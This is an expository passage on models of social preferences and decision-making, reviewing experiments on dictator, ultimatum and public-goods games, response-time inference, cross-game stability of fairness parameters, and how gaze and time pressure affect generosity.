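### Predicting four groups of people

Krajbich and colleagues tested the model on four tasks, each with different people. In the first, 30 dictators each made 70 choices between a selfish option and a fairer one. In the second, 69 people each made 100 such choices, and a "co-dictator" always received the same amount as the person deciding. The third task repeated the second with 30 people but left the co-dictator's payoffs off the screen. In the fourth, 18 responders each accepted or rejected 16 ultimatum offers of 4, 6, 8 or 10 francs out of 20.

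They simulated every choice 1,000 times, using only the amounts of money on offer, and compared the results with people's average choices and response times. The errors below are the average gaps between prediction and data. Errors for response times are percentages of the longest average response time.

| Model | Choices, all tasks | Response times, all tasks | Choices, ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|---|
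| Model from food choices | 5.1% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Fehr–Schmidt | 9.0% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Bolton–Ockenfels | 14.2% | 12.6% | 21.2% |
| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck | 14.7% | 46.6% | 17.3% |

The Bolton–Ockenfels formula describes people who dislike getting more or less than an equal share of the total. Neither it nor Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts response times, so the researchers used each formula's utilities to set the drift in their own model. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model weighs the payoffs as the food model does, but its drift changes as the accumulated evidence approaches a threshold. Its settings also came from a food experiment, but its predictions of response times were very poor. So not every sequential sampling model succeeds in these tasks.

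The comparison is a little unfair to Fehr and Schmidt, who assumed that α and β vary between people. It gives everyone the averages of their assumed distributions, an α of 0.85 and a β of 0.315, so every responder rejects anything below 31% of the money. The two formulas can also be nearly equivalent in a two-person dictator game. A dictator with a β of 0.23 who stays ahead under both options gives the other player's money 0.3 times the weight of her own.

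The tasks with a co-dictator distinguish between the formulas better. Fehr and Schmidt's formula averages over the other players, so adding a co-dictator should halve the weight on the receiver's payoff. Krajbich and colleagues expected no change, because they thought people would ignore the co-dictator's payoff, which always matched their own. The weight they estimated was higher in the second task than in the first, though the people and the payoffs were different too.

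### How one procedure makes people fast or slow

The arithmetic is easier with simpler units. Let the thresholds stay at +1 and −1, and measure time so that the noise has a variance of one per unit of time. If the drift is v, the probability that a person chooses the option she prefers is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2v))

This is the softmax rule for two options, so a learner that assumes softmax choices already makes the same predictions about choices as this model. The model also predicts decision time. On average the total moves by v per unit of time, so its average end point equals v times the average decision time. The total ends at +1 with probability P and at −1 otherwise, so its average end point is 2P − 1, which equals tanh(v). The average decision time is therefore tanh(v)/v.

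The average decision time is about 0.48 with a drift of 2 and about 0.92 with a drift of 0.5. Both people follow the same steps, but one takes nearly twice as long because the options are closer in value to her. The slowest class in the Swiss experiment also took about twice as long as the fastest. A student with a drift of 2 towards accepting, whatever the offer, would accept 24 offers in a row about two-thirds of the time. Her choices would then look just like those of somebody who only checks that her payoff is above zero.

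People can also decide quickly because they require less evidence. If the thresholds are at +b and −b, the probability becomes 1/(1 + exp(−2bv)) and the average time becomes b · tanh(bv)/v.

| Person | Drift | Threshold | Chooses preferred option | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference | 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| Weak preference | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Weak preference, little caution | 0.5 | 0.71 | 67% | 0.48 |

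The first and third people decide equally fast, but one nearly always chooses the option she prefers and the other chooses wrongly a third of the time. Since P depends only on the product of b and v, a researcher who sees only choices can't tell how much of a person's consistency comes from strong preferences and how much from care. The noise parameter λ in the softmax rule combines the two. Response times help to separate them if the model is right.

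### Inferring intuition from speed

Many researchers infer decision procedures from response times, usually by assuming that fast choices are intuitive and slow ones are deliberate. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) argue in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* that this inference fails unless the researcher accounts for how much better one option is than the other for that person. An experimenter who offers mostly attractive selfish options will find that selfish choices are faster, while one who offers options where generosity costs little will find that generous choices are faster.

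Their first example apparently uses the same dictators as the first task above. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, but this does not by itself show that selfishness is the intuitive response. The difference was larger among people who chose the selfish option more often, and almost absent among those who chose each option about half the time. When the researchers estimated α and β for each person and compared choices with similar utility differences, the difference in response time between selfish and generous choices disappeared.

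They also showed that selecting which choices to analyze can make an option look intuitive. In another experiment, 41 people had chosen 216 times between $25 now and a larger sum later, and picked each about equally often. Choices of the immediate money were not significantly faster. The researchers then discarded the 76 choices in which waiting would be attractive to a typical person. In the remaining 140, people took the immediate money 68% of the time and appeared significantly faster when they did.

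The most direct test was a public-goods game, in which each member of a group of four can keep 40 units or contribute some to a common pot. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported in 2012 that fast deciders contributed more in a game where each contributed unit returned 0.5 units to every member, and they concluded that cooperation is intuitive. Krajbich and colleagues had 175 people play with returns of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, where a player loses 0.7 units for each one contributed, the faster half of the players contributed 14% of their units and the slower half 38%. At 0.9, where the loss is only 0.1 units, the faster half contributed 70% and the slower half 58%. At 0.5 the difference was not significant. If fast choices revealed a cooperative instinct, the faster half should have contributed more at all three returns.

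This removes one argument for separate procedures, but it doesn't show that there is only one procedure. In the dictator game, the researchers measured the strength of people's preferences from the same choices whose speed they wanted to explain. If someone always took the larger amount as a matter of policy, the formula would assign her strong selfish preferences, and her quick answers would look like the result of easy choices. Five of the 30 dictators chose the selfish option every time, and the researchers excluded them because they had no generous choices to compare. The analysis therefore left out the people most likely to be following a simple rule.

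*Rethinking fast and slow* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues, 2016) replies that the critique applies only to theories that label particular answers as intuitive or deliberate. It defends a theory in which people deliberate when they notice that their first impulses conflict, and cites experiments in which a stereotype pointed to one answer and the statistics to another. Making the statistics more extreme slowed people who answered with the stereotype, but had no effect on those who answered with the statistics. A simple sequential sampling model doesn't obviously predict that. The example at least shows that response times can be informative when an experimenter changes one part of a problem.

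The faster of two choices may still be too slow to be a reflex. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann cite this point from a commentary by Myrseth and Wollbrant, and it seems to apply to selfish choices that took 2.8 seconds.

### Fast mistakes

Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2018), in *Error-Prone Inference from Response Time*, raise the different problem that people who answer quickly may not be choosing what they want. In the usual public-goods game, a player earns most by giving nothing, so any mistake looks like generosity. They designed a game in which each player had $10 and would earn most by giving $3 in one version and $7 in the other. Giving less than this cost the player money and hurt everybody else in the group. Neither a selfish nor a generous person should want to do that, so the researchers could count such contributions as mistakes.

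The faster half of the 160 players made 73% of these mistakes. They gave about the same in both versions, averaging $5.54 in the $3 version and $6.08 in the $7 version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The slower half gave $4.56 and $7.05. A researcher who ran only one version would therefore have concluded that fast people were more generous if it was the $3 version, or less generous if it was the $7 version. Recalde and colleagues found the same pattern when they imposed time limits, and mistakes became much rarer as people repeated the game.

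A sequential sampling model with low thresholds would produce fast, error-prone choices like these. But someone who didn't understand the payoff table and picked a number near the middle would behave in much the same way while using a different procedure. Recalde and colleagues leave open whether the cause was inattention, confusion or lack of motivation.

### What an average can hide

Krajbich and colleagues say they designed their food-choice model to predict averages, not to account for differences between people. They expected such differences to average out in a large enough dataset. That is only roughly true, because neither the probability of a choice nor the time it takes changes linearly with drift. If one dictator has a drift of 2 towards the selfish option and another has a drift of 1 towards the fair one, their average drift is 0.5 towards the selfish option. Two people who both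 had that drift would choose selfishly 73% of the time and take 0.92 units of time, but this pair would choose selfishly 55% of the time and take 0.62.

The people in the first task certainly differed. Even if every choice had a 90% chance of being selfish, only about one dictator in 1,600 would choose selfishly 70 times in a row, but five out of 30 did. These five must at least have given the other player's money less weight than the rest did, and they may also have stopped looking at it. An average curve could fit to within a few percentage points in either case, and also if a minority used a checklist.

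The ultimatum data are a particularly weak test of the checklists because they come from 18 people and none of the four offers was very low. The model predicts that people will be slowest near 23% of the money and faster at both extremes, so they should reject a very low offer quickly. Under Hertwig and colleagues' priority tree, a responder accepts an equal split early and needs further checks for anything lower. Both accounts therefore predict that people will accept 10 francs out of 20 faster than they decide about 4 or 6. They disagree about very low offers, such as 1 franc.

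### Fitting the model to each person

Hutcherson, Bushong and Rangel (2015), in *A Neurocomputational Model of Altruistic Choice and Its Implications*, fit a sequential sampling model to individuals. In a brain scanner, each of 51 men chose 180 times between $50 for each player and a proposal that gave one player more than $50 and the other less. The model had five parameters for each man: the weight on his own money, the weight on the other person's money, the time he needed for things other than deciding, the height of his thresholds, and how fast the thresholds fell during each choice.

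The researchers estimated these from a random half of each man's choices and predicted the other half. Across people, the predictions correlated at 0.94 with how generous the men were and at 0.96 with how long they took. These correlations are high, but the test is fairly easy, because someone who is slow in half of his choices will usually be slow in the rest. Predicting which proposals a given man will accept, and which he will be slow on, is harder. The average correlations for those predictions were 0.88 for choices and 0.53 for response times, so much of the variation in timing remained unexplained.

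On average, the men gave another person's dollar about a sixth of the weight of their own, but some gave it negative weight. The share of generous choices ranged from 0% to 61% across the men. Generous choices took longer than selfish ones (2.30 seconds versus 2.13), and the gap was smaller for more generous men. The model predicted both patterns without a separate system for self-control.

The model also predicted that men with lower thresholds would be more generous even if they cared no more about the other person. The selfish option is nearly always better by a mostly selfish man's own weights, so when noise carries him to the wrong threshold, he usually gives money away. Hutcherson and colleagues estimated that 49% of generous choices were mistakes in this sense, compared with 10% of selfish ones. Anyone who inferred these men's preferences only from how much they gave would overestimate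 how kind some of them were.

However, the researchers identified the mistakes using weights they had estimated with the model. If a man turned down most expensive acts of generosity but occasionally agreed to one because he felt he had kept enough, the model would classify his gifts as mistakes. A computer reversed 40% of all choices after the men had made them, and the researchers used these reversals as a check. A brain region that responds to good outcomes was more active when the computer reversed a generous choice than when it reversed a selfish one, and the difference was larger in men whose generous choices the model more often classified as mistakes. Hutcherson and colleagues suggest that the men were relieved. That fits their account, but a man who was proud of offering the money and pleased to keep it anyway might show the same activity.

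The model also predicted choices less well when the proposal left the man with less than the other person. Letting all the settings depend on who would be ahead improved the fit. When a man would be behind, his weight on his own money rose, his weight on the other person's money fell, and his thresholds went up. Fehr and Schmidt's formula has different weights for being ahead and behind, but a change in thresholds is harder to describe as a preference. The change suggests that some men first noticed who would be ahead and then decided how carefully to weigh the rest, which is close to a sequence of checks.

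### What a test of individuals would need

Chen and Fischbacher's finding that people slow down when their motives conflict partly tests the model, in which conflict itself should not affect response times. Gaining 21 points while the other player loses nothing gives the same drift as gaining 30 while the other player loses 30. If someone takes longer over the second choice, the simple version of the model is wrong for that person, though a version with more noise in complicated choices might still be right.

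A proper test would fit both a sequential sampling model and a set of checklists to each person, then compare how well they predicted held-out choices and response times. A good fit alone would be weak evidence, because researchers keep adding parameters to these models. *A neurocomputational account of the link between social perception and social action* (2025) describes a version with a separate weight on equality and a starting point that can be closer to one threshold than the other. Someone who starts close to "accept" will accept most offers quickly, much like someone who follows a rule of accepting everything.

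The offers would have to be ones for which the two accounts predict different responses or response times. A responder who only checks whether her payoff is above zero should take as long to accept 100 points as 800, while one who accumulates evidence about her own payoff should accept 800 faster. A responder who checks whether she gets less than the proposer should treat 490:510 and 100:900 the same way, provided any later checks also give the same results for both. One who weighs the payoffs should change her answer somewhere between those two offers and take longer to decide on offers near that point.

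This would take many more decisions than anyone in these experiments made. According to Krajbich and colleagues, researchers who compare sequential sampling models typically collect about 1,000 choices per person. Their own four tasks had between 16 and 100 choices, and the Swiss responders made 24. So many repetitions might encourage shortcuts, and someone who starts by weighing the payoffs might end up following a checklist, so researchers would also need to compare each person's early and late decisions.

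## Whether preferences fitted in one game predict the same person in another

Hutcherson and colleagues used half of each man's choices in a task to predict the other half. Predicting what he would do in a different game is harder and a better test of whether people share a decision procedure. If Anna and Marc weigh the same considerations and differ only in how much weight they give each one, a researcher who estimates their α and β in one game should be able to predict what each does in another.

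Inverse reinforcement learning depends on the same kind of transfer. If Anna's α describes only how she answers ultimatum offers, a machine that has learned it will mispredict her choices when the game changes.

A failed prediction doesn't prove that people use different procedures, though. Anna may have answered carelessly, she may expect other players to behave differently in the two games, or she may care about different things in each.

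### Four games with the same people

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, had 72 people at Royal Holloway, University of London, play four games, taking both roles in any game that had two. Nobody learned what anyone else had done until the end, when the researchers drew one game at random and paid people for how they did in it.

They estimated α from an ultimatum game over £20. Someone who turned down £5 and accepted £6 was presumably indifferent at about £5.50, which gives an α of 0.61. They estimated β from a modified dictator game with 21 choices between keeping all £20 and an equal split that ranged from nothing each to £20 each. Someone who first preferred the equal split when it reached £11 each has a β of about 0.48. They left out eleven people who switched back and forth in ways that fit no single α or β, after checking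 that this didn't affect the results, and analysed the other 61.

The third game was a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first and the other responded. If both cooperated, they got £14 each, and if both defected, they got £10 each. A player who defected while the other cooperated got £17 and left the other with £7. The fourth was a public-good game in which each of two players could contribute up to £10, and every pound contributed paid each player 70p.

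In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a second mover whose partner has cooperated can choose £14 each, worth 14 to her, or £17 for herself and £7 for her partner, worth 17 − 10β. The formula predicts that she will cooperate if her β is above 0.3. The same threshold applies to the public-good game, where contributing £1 costs the giver 30p and reduces her lead by £1, so someone with a β below 0.3 is predicted to contribute nothing.

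| Decision | Who should make it | Number predicted | Number who did | Share among those predicted | Share among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | β above 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 55% | 42% |
| Contribute nothing | β below 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 35% | 24% |
| Cooperate as first mover | α below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 33% | 35% |
| Cooperate after the other cooperated | β above 0.3 | 41 | 23 | 46% | 20% |

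The number of people who made each of the first three decisions did not differ significantly from the number predicted, but they were mostly not the people predicted to make them. Of the 20 people predicted to contribute nothing, 13 contributed something. β had a correlation of 0.13 with contributions and the same correlation with ultimatum offers.

The last row shows the reverse. The formula predicted nearly twice as many cooperators as there were, but people with a high β were more likely to cooperate. The difference between 46% and 20% was not quite significant (p = 0.055), but the correlation between β and cooperation (0.34) clearly was.

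A model can therefore match a group's behaviour but describe its individual members poorly. Krajbich and colleagues tested their food-choice model only against averages, so it may have succeeded without describing individuals well.

Pooling everyone's data would hide the problem. Blanco and colleagues fitted one α and one β to all 61 people, using a softmax choice rule, and got 0.91 and 0.38, close to the averages that Fehr and Schmidt had assumed. The only warning sign was the amount of noise. At the fitted noise level, the model predicts that people choose an option worth £5 more to them only 59% of the time, partly because the noise term also has to account for differences between people.

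### What people expect of each other

Cooperating after the other player has cooperated is the only decision in the table that never depends on a person's expectations. The second mover already knows what the other player did, and her own move ends the game, whereas a first mover has to guess how the other player will reply. Someone with an α of 0.5 should cooperate first if she thinks the chance of a cooperative reply is above two thirds, and someone with an α of zero should if she thinks it is above 43%. Only 38% of second movers cooperated, so nobody with accurate expectations and an α of zero or more should have cooperated first, but 21 people did.

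People seem to base such expectations partly on what they would do themselves. Those who cooperated as second movers were more likely to cooperate as first movers (a correlation of 0.43), although nothing in the formula implies this. Those who demanded more as responders also offered more as proposers (0.40). In a follow-up experiment with Alexander Koch, the researchers asked people what they expected others to do. The correlation between first and second moves came mainly from cooperators expecting more cooperation.

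Unmeasured beliefs could therefore explain why α failed to predict first moves, even if everyone was weighing payoffs in the same way. Beliefs explain less about offers and contributions. Under the formula, someone with a β above 0.5 should offer half, whatever she expects the responder to accept, but 15 of the 33 such people offered less. Someone with a β below 0.3 should contribute nothing, whatever she expects the other player to give, so beliefs can't account for the 13 who contributed. Nor can they explain the choices of 22 second movers who had preferred £14 each, or an even smaller equal split, to keeping £20 and leaving the other player with nothing. These people had paid at least £6 to close a £20 gap, yet they would not pay £3 to close a £10 gap with someone who had just cooperated with them. Perhaps large gaps bother people disproportionately, as Fehr and Schmidt suggested, or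 perhaps people treat sharing a windfall differently from returning a favour.

### Three types that carry over

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, got better results with many more choices per person. They invited students in Zurich to two sessions three months apart and had them make 117 choices between two divisions of money in each. Some were plain dictator choices. In others, the second player had first given up a third division, a move that was either kind or unkind to the student. They dropped 14 of the 174 students who came to both sessions for very inconsistent choices.

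Their utility function for a student is

U = (1 − w) · own payoff + w · other's payoff

where the weight w has one value when she is ahead and another when she is behind, and shifts if the other player has been kind or unkind. Without those shifts, this is Fehr and Schmidt's formula, with w equal to β when she is ahead and to −α when she is behind. The researchers added a softmax choice rule and sorted the students with a finite mixture model, without specifying in advance what the types would be like. Three types gave the clearest sorting:

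| Type | Share, first session | Share, second session | w when ahead | w when behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | 40% | 36% | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Moderately altruistic | 47% | 54% | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Behindness averse | 12% | 10% | −0.15 (not significant) | −0.44 |

The weights in the table are from the first session. When ahead, a strong altruist would pay 86 cents to give the other player an extra dollar, and a moderate altruist would pay 15 cents. A behindness-averse student would pay about 30 cents to take a dollar from someone who has more. Bruhin and colleagues report 78 cents, but their own formula gives 30. No purely selfish type appeared, although simulations showed that the method would have found one.

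Three months later, 76% of the students were still of the same type, compared with the 41% expected by chance. The two altruistic types were fairly stable, but only nine of the 19 behindness-averse students were still behindness-averse.

The second session also included new games. In ten trust games, another player could leave both with 600 points or trust the student with 1,200. A trusted student could keep all 1,200 or give the other player 900, which cost her from 0 to 900 points depending on the game. In two other games, she could pay up to 30 points to raise or lower the other player's payoff by ten times as much, depending on what that player had done.

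| Basis of prediction | Variance explained, trust games | Variance explained, reward and punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Personality, ability and background only | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Adding predictions from the student's type | 34.9% | 26.7% |
| Adding predictions from her own estimates instead | 34.3% | 25.1% |
| Adding both | 37.4% | 30.2% |

Knowing a student's type was about as useful as having estimates fitted to her alone. Bruhin and colleagues suggest that individual estimates pick up noise, which averages out within a type.

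These figures overstate how well preferences carry over. A student's personality is the same in all ten trust games, so it can't explain why she repays trust when it costs 100 points but not when it costs 800. The type predictions take the cost into account, and almost everyone becomes less generous as the cost rises, so some of the jump from 6% to 35% must come from including the cost and not from knowing the student's type. The types did differ in the expected direction, though, with strong altruists by far the most likely to repay trust.

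In all of these new games, the student moved last, knowing what the other player had done. They resemble the one decision in which Blanco and colleagues found that β helped. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because both found some transfer to decisions that don't require guessing what the other player will do, and Bruhin and colleagues didn't test any others.

Some of the predictions also failed. The second-session weights imply that a strong altruist repays trust up to a cost of about 880 points, that a moderate altruist stops at about 90, and that a behindness-averse student never repays. But the behindness-averse students repaid about as often as the moderate altruists, and both did so frequently at low and medium costs. The weights also imply that neither kind of altruist would ever pay to punish, but both did when the other player had taken 900 and left them 300 instead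 of choosing 600 each.

The types fit the ultimatum game even less well. Both kinds of altruist put a positive weight on the other player's money even when they are behind and he has been unkind, so they should accept every offer. Apart from occasional mistakes, only the behindness-averse students, about one in eight, should refuse 800:200. In the experiment by Fischbacher and colleagues, also with students in Zurich, a third refused it when the proposer could have chosen 500:500. The two experiments used different students, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

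The list of types may not apply to other populations either. Bruhin and colleagues cite a study of 3,500 people in Germany in which about two thirds disliked both being ahead and being behind, which is true of none of their own three types. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026) found that many MBA students at an Ivy League university fell outside the standard fairness types. These students tended to be "weak meritocrats", who tolerate more inequality than the usual categories allow for.

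### Four "decision strategies" for unequal players

Bruhin and colleagues treat their types as groups of people with different preferences. Huijsmans, Vahed and colleagues (2024), in *Competing fairness ideals underlie wealth inequality across decision contexts*, call theirs "decision strategies", which suggests differences in how people decide. In an online experiment, they gave 108 Americans a bonus of $0.19, $0.75 or $3.00, paired each with someone who had one of the same three amounts, and asked them to divide another dollar. Each person did this as both a dictator and an ultimatum proposer.

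People gave more when they had the larger bonus. As dictators, people with a $3.00 bonus gave 45 cents to someone with a $0.19 bonus, while people with $0.19 gave 10 cents to someone with $3.00. In the ultimatum game, these amounts were 67 and 20 cents.

Huijsmans and colleagues distinguish two ideas of fairness. A "table egalitarian" splits the dollar equally and ignores the bonuses. A "total egalitarian" uses the dollar to make the players' total wealth as equal as possible. The model combines both ideas with self-interest:

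U = φ · m − (1 − φ) · [θ · I_table + (1 − θ) · I_total]

Here m is the money a person keeps, I_table is the inequality in how she splits the dollar, and I_total is the inequality in total wealth. φ measures self-interest, and θ measures how much she favours the table view over the total view. The researchers estimated φ and θ for each person in each game and clustered the results into four groups.

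| Group | As dictators | As ultimatum proposers |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-self | 29% | 6% |
| Table egalitarian | 26% | 53% |
| Total egalitarian | 27% | 31% |
| Moral opportunist | 19% | 10% |

The researchers describe the moral opportunists as following a rule of using whichever idea of fairness costs them less. An opportunist with a $3.00 bonus, dividing a dollar with someone whose bonus is $0.19, splits it equally, because total equality would mean giving it all away. If the bonuses are reversed, she appeals to total equality and keeps the dollar.

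But someone who simply weighs everything up can do exactly the same. Suppose the model measures inequality by the plain gap in dollars, as Fehr and Schmidt do, and she gives the two ideas equal weight. Between the split that fits one idea and the split that fits the other, any move towards one is an equal move away from the other, so the two effects cancel out. Even slight self-interest is then enough to make her always choose the cheaper split.

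These groups are regions of a two-parameter space, so a person's group doesn't show which steps they went through to decide. A total egalitarian may calculate the gap in wealth or follow a rule such as "the richer person pays". People in different groups may well use different procedures, but the clustering would give the same result if all 108 people used the same one.

Movement between the groups is also hard to interpret. Of the 31 people who were pro-self as dictators, 20 became table egalitarians as proposers. They probably hadn't come to care more about fairness. A selfish proposer who fears rejection may offer half, and the model has no term for that fear, as Huijsmans and colleagues acknowledge. These people's preferences and decision procedure may both have stayed the same while the estimates changed.

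People's view of existing wealth was more consistent. The correlation between θ in the two games was 0.51, and 40 of the 57 people who were egalitarians of either kind as dictators stayed in the same group. The correlation might have been higher without the most selfish people, whose choices contain hardly any information about θ because it drops out of the formula as φ approaches one.

### Noise and context

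A correlation of 0.51 may sound modest, but random error limits how high it could be. If two measurements contain independent errors, then

observed correlation = true correlation · √(r₁ · r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of each measurement with a repeat of itself. Fehr and Charness (2025), in *Supplemental Appendix for Social Preferences*, report that the individual weights in Bruhin and colleagues' two sessions correlated at 0.48 and 0.56. In a broader Swiss sample of 415 people, measured three years apart, the figures were 0.46 and 0.43, and people made exactly the same choice about 55% of the time. If a measurement correlates with its own repeat at only 0.5, perfect transfer between two such measurements would produce a correlation of about 0.5. The true limit within a single session is presumably higher, since people change less in an hour than in three months.

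Noise may also hide some transfer in Blanco and colleagues' data. With 61 people, a correlation of 0.13 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.13 and 0.37. But noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a person's single choice as second mover predicted her contribution to the public good with a correlation of 0.41 and her ultimatum offer with one of 0.49. Those decisions were therefore consistent enough to predict, but β was a poor predictor of them.

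Blanco and colleagues think that different games bring out different motives, such as a dislike of inequality in one and a wish to return favours in another, and that someone can feel one motive strongly and the other weakly. The formula can fit the behaviour each motive produces, so it works for one game at a time.

Preferences that look unstable under one theory may be stable under another. Fehr and Charness illustrate this with an experiment by Sally Blount, in which either a proposer or a random device chose the ultimatum offer. Someone who dislikes inequality should reject a low offer in both cases, while someone who wants to punish unkindness should reject it only when a person made it. If she rejects only the person's offer, a researcher who has fitted an inequality-aversion parameter α will conclude that her preferences changed, even though she wanted to punish unkindness throughout.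 The researcher can detect this mistake by changing the source of the offer while keeping the payoffs fixed, but usually not by comparing two whole games.

Even the way the money is described can change people's choices. Drouvelis and Gavassa-Pérez (2024), in *Redistribution Over Gains and Losses*, found that people were more selfish when dividing losses than equivalent gains. They attribute the differences between individuals to a mix of social preferences, loss aversion, and moral rules about avoiding blame and earning praise.

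Transfer also seems to depend on how similar two tasks are. Kosfeld and Sharafi (2023) tested whether survey answers predicted how students in Tehran behaved in experimental games. Answers about a hypothetical version of the same game predicted behaviour, but answers to general questions about what the students were like mostly did not, with altruism as a partial exception.

### Signs of a rule

Some results are what one would expect if people were following rules. Eight of Blanco and colleagues' 61 people accepted nothing below half in the ultimatum game, much like Marc. The formula gives them an α of at least 4.5, so they should cooperate as first movers only if they are more than 92% sure of a cooperative reply, and they should be reluctant to contribute to a public good because they might end up with less than others. Yet people with an α above 2 were more likely than the rest to contribute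 their entire £10. If Marc refuses low offers because he applies a test to offers, he has no reason to be cautious elsewhere. But he might also expect everyone else to be as fair as he demands, and the result could be chance, since the researchers made many comparisons.

Seven people also turned down ultimatum offers that gave them too much. Taken literally, these refusals imply a β above one, but only two people showed a β that high as dictators. Blanco and colleagues regard the refusals as cheap talk, because hardly anyone would make such an offer. A rule that accepts only roughly equal splits would also produce these refusals.

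Evidence from ratings also suggests that part of the trouble may lie in how people turn preferences into choices. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that nobody minds being ahead more than being behind, but 23 of the 61 people violated this. *Estimating Social Preferences Using Stated Satisfaction* (2021) instead asked people to rate their satisfaction with payments that kept their own amount fixed while the other person's varied, and the results supported Fehr and Schmidt's model. People's feelings about inequality may fit the model better than their choices do. But a rating is a different kind of answer, and people may not act on everything that dissatisfies them.

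The formula doesn't capture the clearest pattern in Blanco and colleagues' data. Nine people offered half in the ultimatum game, cooperated in both roles of the prisoner's dilemma and contributed at least half of their money to the public good. Eleven others did none of these things. If the four decisions were unrelated, about eight people would fall into these two groups combined, not 20. The researchers suggest that the 20 recognized a norm of cooperating and expecting cooperation in return, which some followed and others broke. They add that a utility function with a term for withdrawing goodwill from people who misbehave would also fit the cooperators. Either account would predict the nine cooperators' choices in a new game better than their α and β do.

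## What gaze and time pressure show about dividing money

A person who accepts only equal splits and a person who weighs both payoffs can make the same choices throughout an experiment. But they need different information, and a researcher can record which payoffs each person looks at, in what order, and when they stop looking. Eye-trackers measure this directly. A cheaper method hides each payoff behind a box on the screen and logs which boxes the person opens with the mouse.

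Hertwig and colleagues' decision trees predict which payoffs a person looks at, but their Zurich experiment could test this only through response times. For example, someone using the selfish tree never needs the other player's payoff. A deadline makes differences in what people look at easier to see, because a person who runs out of time has to choose based on what she looked at first.

### The payoff people see first

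*Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice* (Teoh, Yao and colleagues, 2020) tracked the eye movements of 60 people in a dictator game, where one player decides how much money both receive. Each person made 160 choices between $50 for each player and a proposal that gave one player more and the other less. They had 1.5 seconds for half of the choices and 10 seconds for the rest.

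Participants chose generously 36.5% of the time under the short deadline and 41.1% under the long one. The lower rate under the short deadline, which might suggest a selfish first impulse, did not reappear in two further experiments with 65 and 49 people. Individuals differed a good deal, with some becoming more generous under pressure and others less.

Under the short deadline, people looked more at their own payoff than at the other player's for roughly the first 0.3 seconds. Under the long deadline, this bias was not significant. People who looked more at their own payoff early on made fewer generous choices. This link was stronger under time pressure, but the extra effect of pressure explained only about 1% of the variation.

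Selfish people may look first at what they care about, so a correlation between gaze and choice doesn't show that looking changes choices. An online experiment with 200 people tested this by hiding each payoff until the person clicked on it and, on some trials, requiring them to open a particular payoff first. With three seconds to decide, people who had to open the other player's payoff first had more than twice the odds of choosing generously. With up to ten seconds, the order made no detectable difference.

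Anna presumably wants the same outcome whichever box a computer makes her open first. If the order changes her choice, that effect comes from how she decides, and a learner that attributes it to her preferences will be wrong. But the order she picks for herself is still evidence about her preferences. People who were more generous when the computer set the order were also more likely to open the other player's payoff first when free to choose.

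Teoh and colleagues built both effects into a sequential sampling model. The evidence for a proposal at any moment is

V = A_self · w_self · (own payoff) + A_other · w_other · (other's payoff) + w_fair · (gap between them) + noise

Each A is 1 while the person is looking at that payoff and 1 − θ when she has seen it but is looking elsewhere. A payoff she has not yet seen has no weight, and the gap between the payoffs has weight only once she has seen both. Everyone follows the same steps in this model, but the order of looking is a setting that varies between people and between trials.

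The researchers fitted the model to half of each person's choices and predicted how much time pressure would change their generosity in the other half. The predictions correlated at 0.48 with the actual changes, against 0.22 for a model that ignored gaze. The comparison somewhat favors the gaze model, which apparently also used where people looked on the trials it was predicting. The weights weren't entirely fixed, since people gave more weight to their own money and to equality under pressure, but these shifts didn't predict whose generosity would change.

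### What a learner with fixed weights would infer

Suppose Anna is a dictator who gives her own money a weight of 0.6 and the other player's a weight of 0.4. As long as she has more than the other player, these weights match Fehr and Schmidt's formula with a β of 0.4. She can give up 10 points so that the other player gets 30 more, which is worth −0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · 30 = 6 to her. With a λ of 0.2 in the softmax rule, she gives up the points 77% of the time.

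Suppose a deadline means that she sees only her own payoffs on half of the choices. On those, giving appears to have a value of −6, and she gives 23% of the time. Across all choices, she gives 50% of the time. A learner that knows her λ but assumes she always weighs both payoffs will conclude that giving has a net value of zero to her, and will therefore infer a β of 0.25.

| What Anna sees | How often she gives | β the learner infers |
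|---|---|---|
| Both players' payoffs every time | 77% | 0.40 |
| Only her own payoffs on half of the choices | 50% | 0.25 |
| Only the other player's payoffs on half of the choices | 84% | 0.46 |

Her weights are the same in all three rows.

More data may not reveal the mistake right away. If giving up 10 points would bring the other player 60, the Anna who often sees only her own payoffs gives 60% of the time. A learner that can also adjust λ will fit both results exactly with a β of 0.25 and a λ of about 0.055, and will infer that the deadline has made her more selfish and more erratic. A third kind of choice, in which her 10 points bring the other player only 10, would expose the error. The learner predicts that she will give 43% of the time, but she gives 32%.

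Seeing only one side's payoff on half of the choices is realistic. Teoh, Cho and Hutcherson (2025) found in *Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints* that dictators with 1.5 seconds to decide chose without seeing both payoffs about 60% of the time, compared with 6% when they had ten seconds.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023) estimated β this way in *Intrachoice Dynamics Shape Social Decisions*. They had 117 students choose between a selfish and a generous division of money. The students chose generously 62% of the time with no time limit, 51% with a two-second limit, and 66% after a compulsory ten-second wait. The researchers fitted a separate β to each student in each condition and described the differences as changes in preference. A machine acting for one of these students would have three values of β to choose from, and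 it could not tell from the choices alone which was right.

### A head start for one option

Time pressure could also change choices without changing what people look at. In *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, Chen and Krajbich (2018) gave 102 people 200 choices of the same sort. Under a two-second limit, generous people became more generous and selfish people more selfish. A simple sequential sampling model predicts the opposite, because time pressure lowers the decision threshold, which makes everybody's choices more random.

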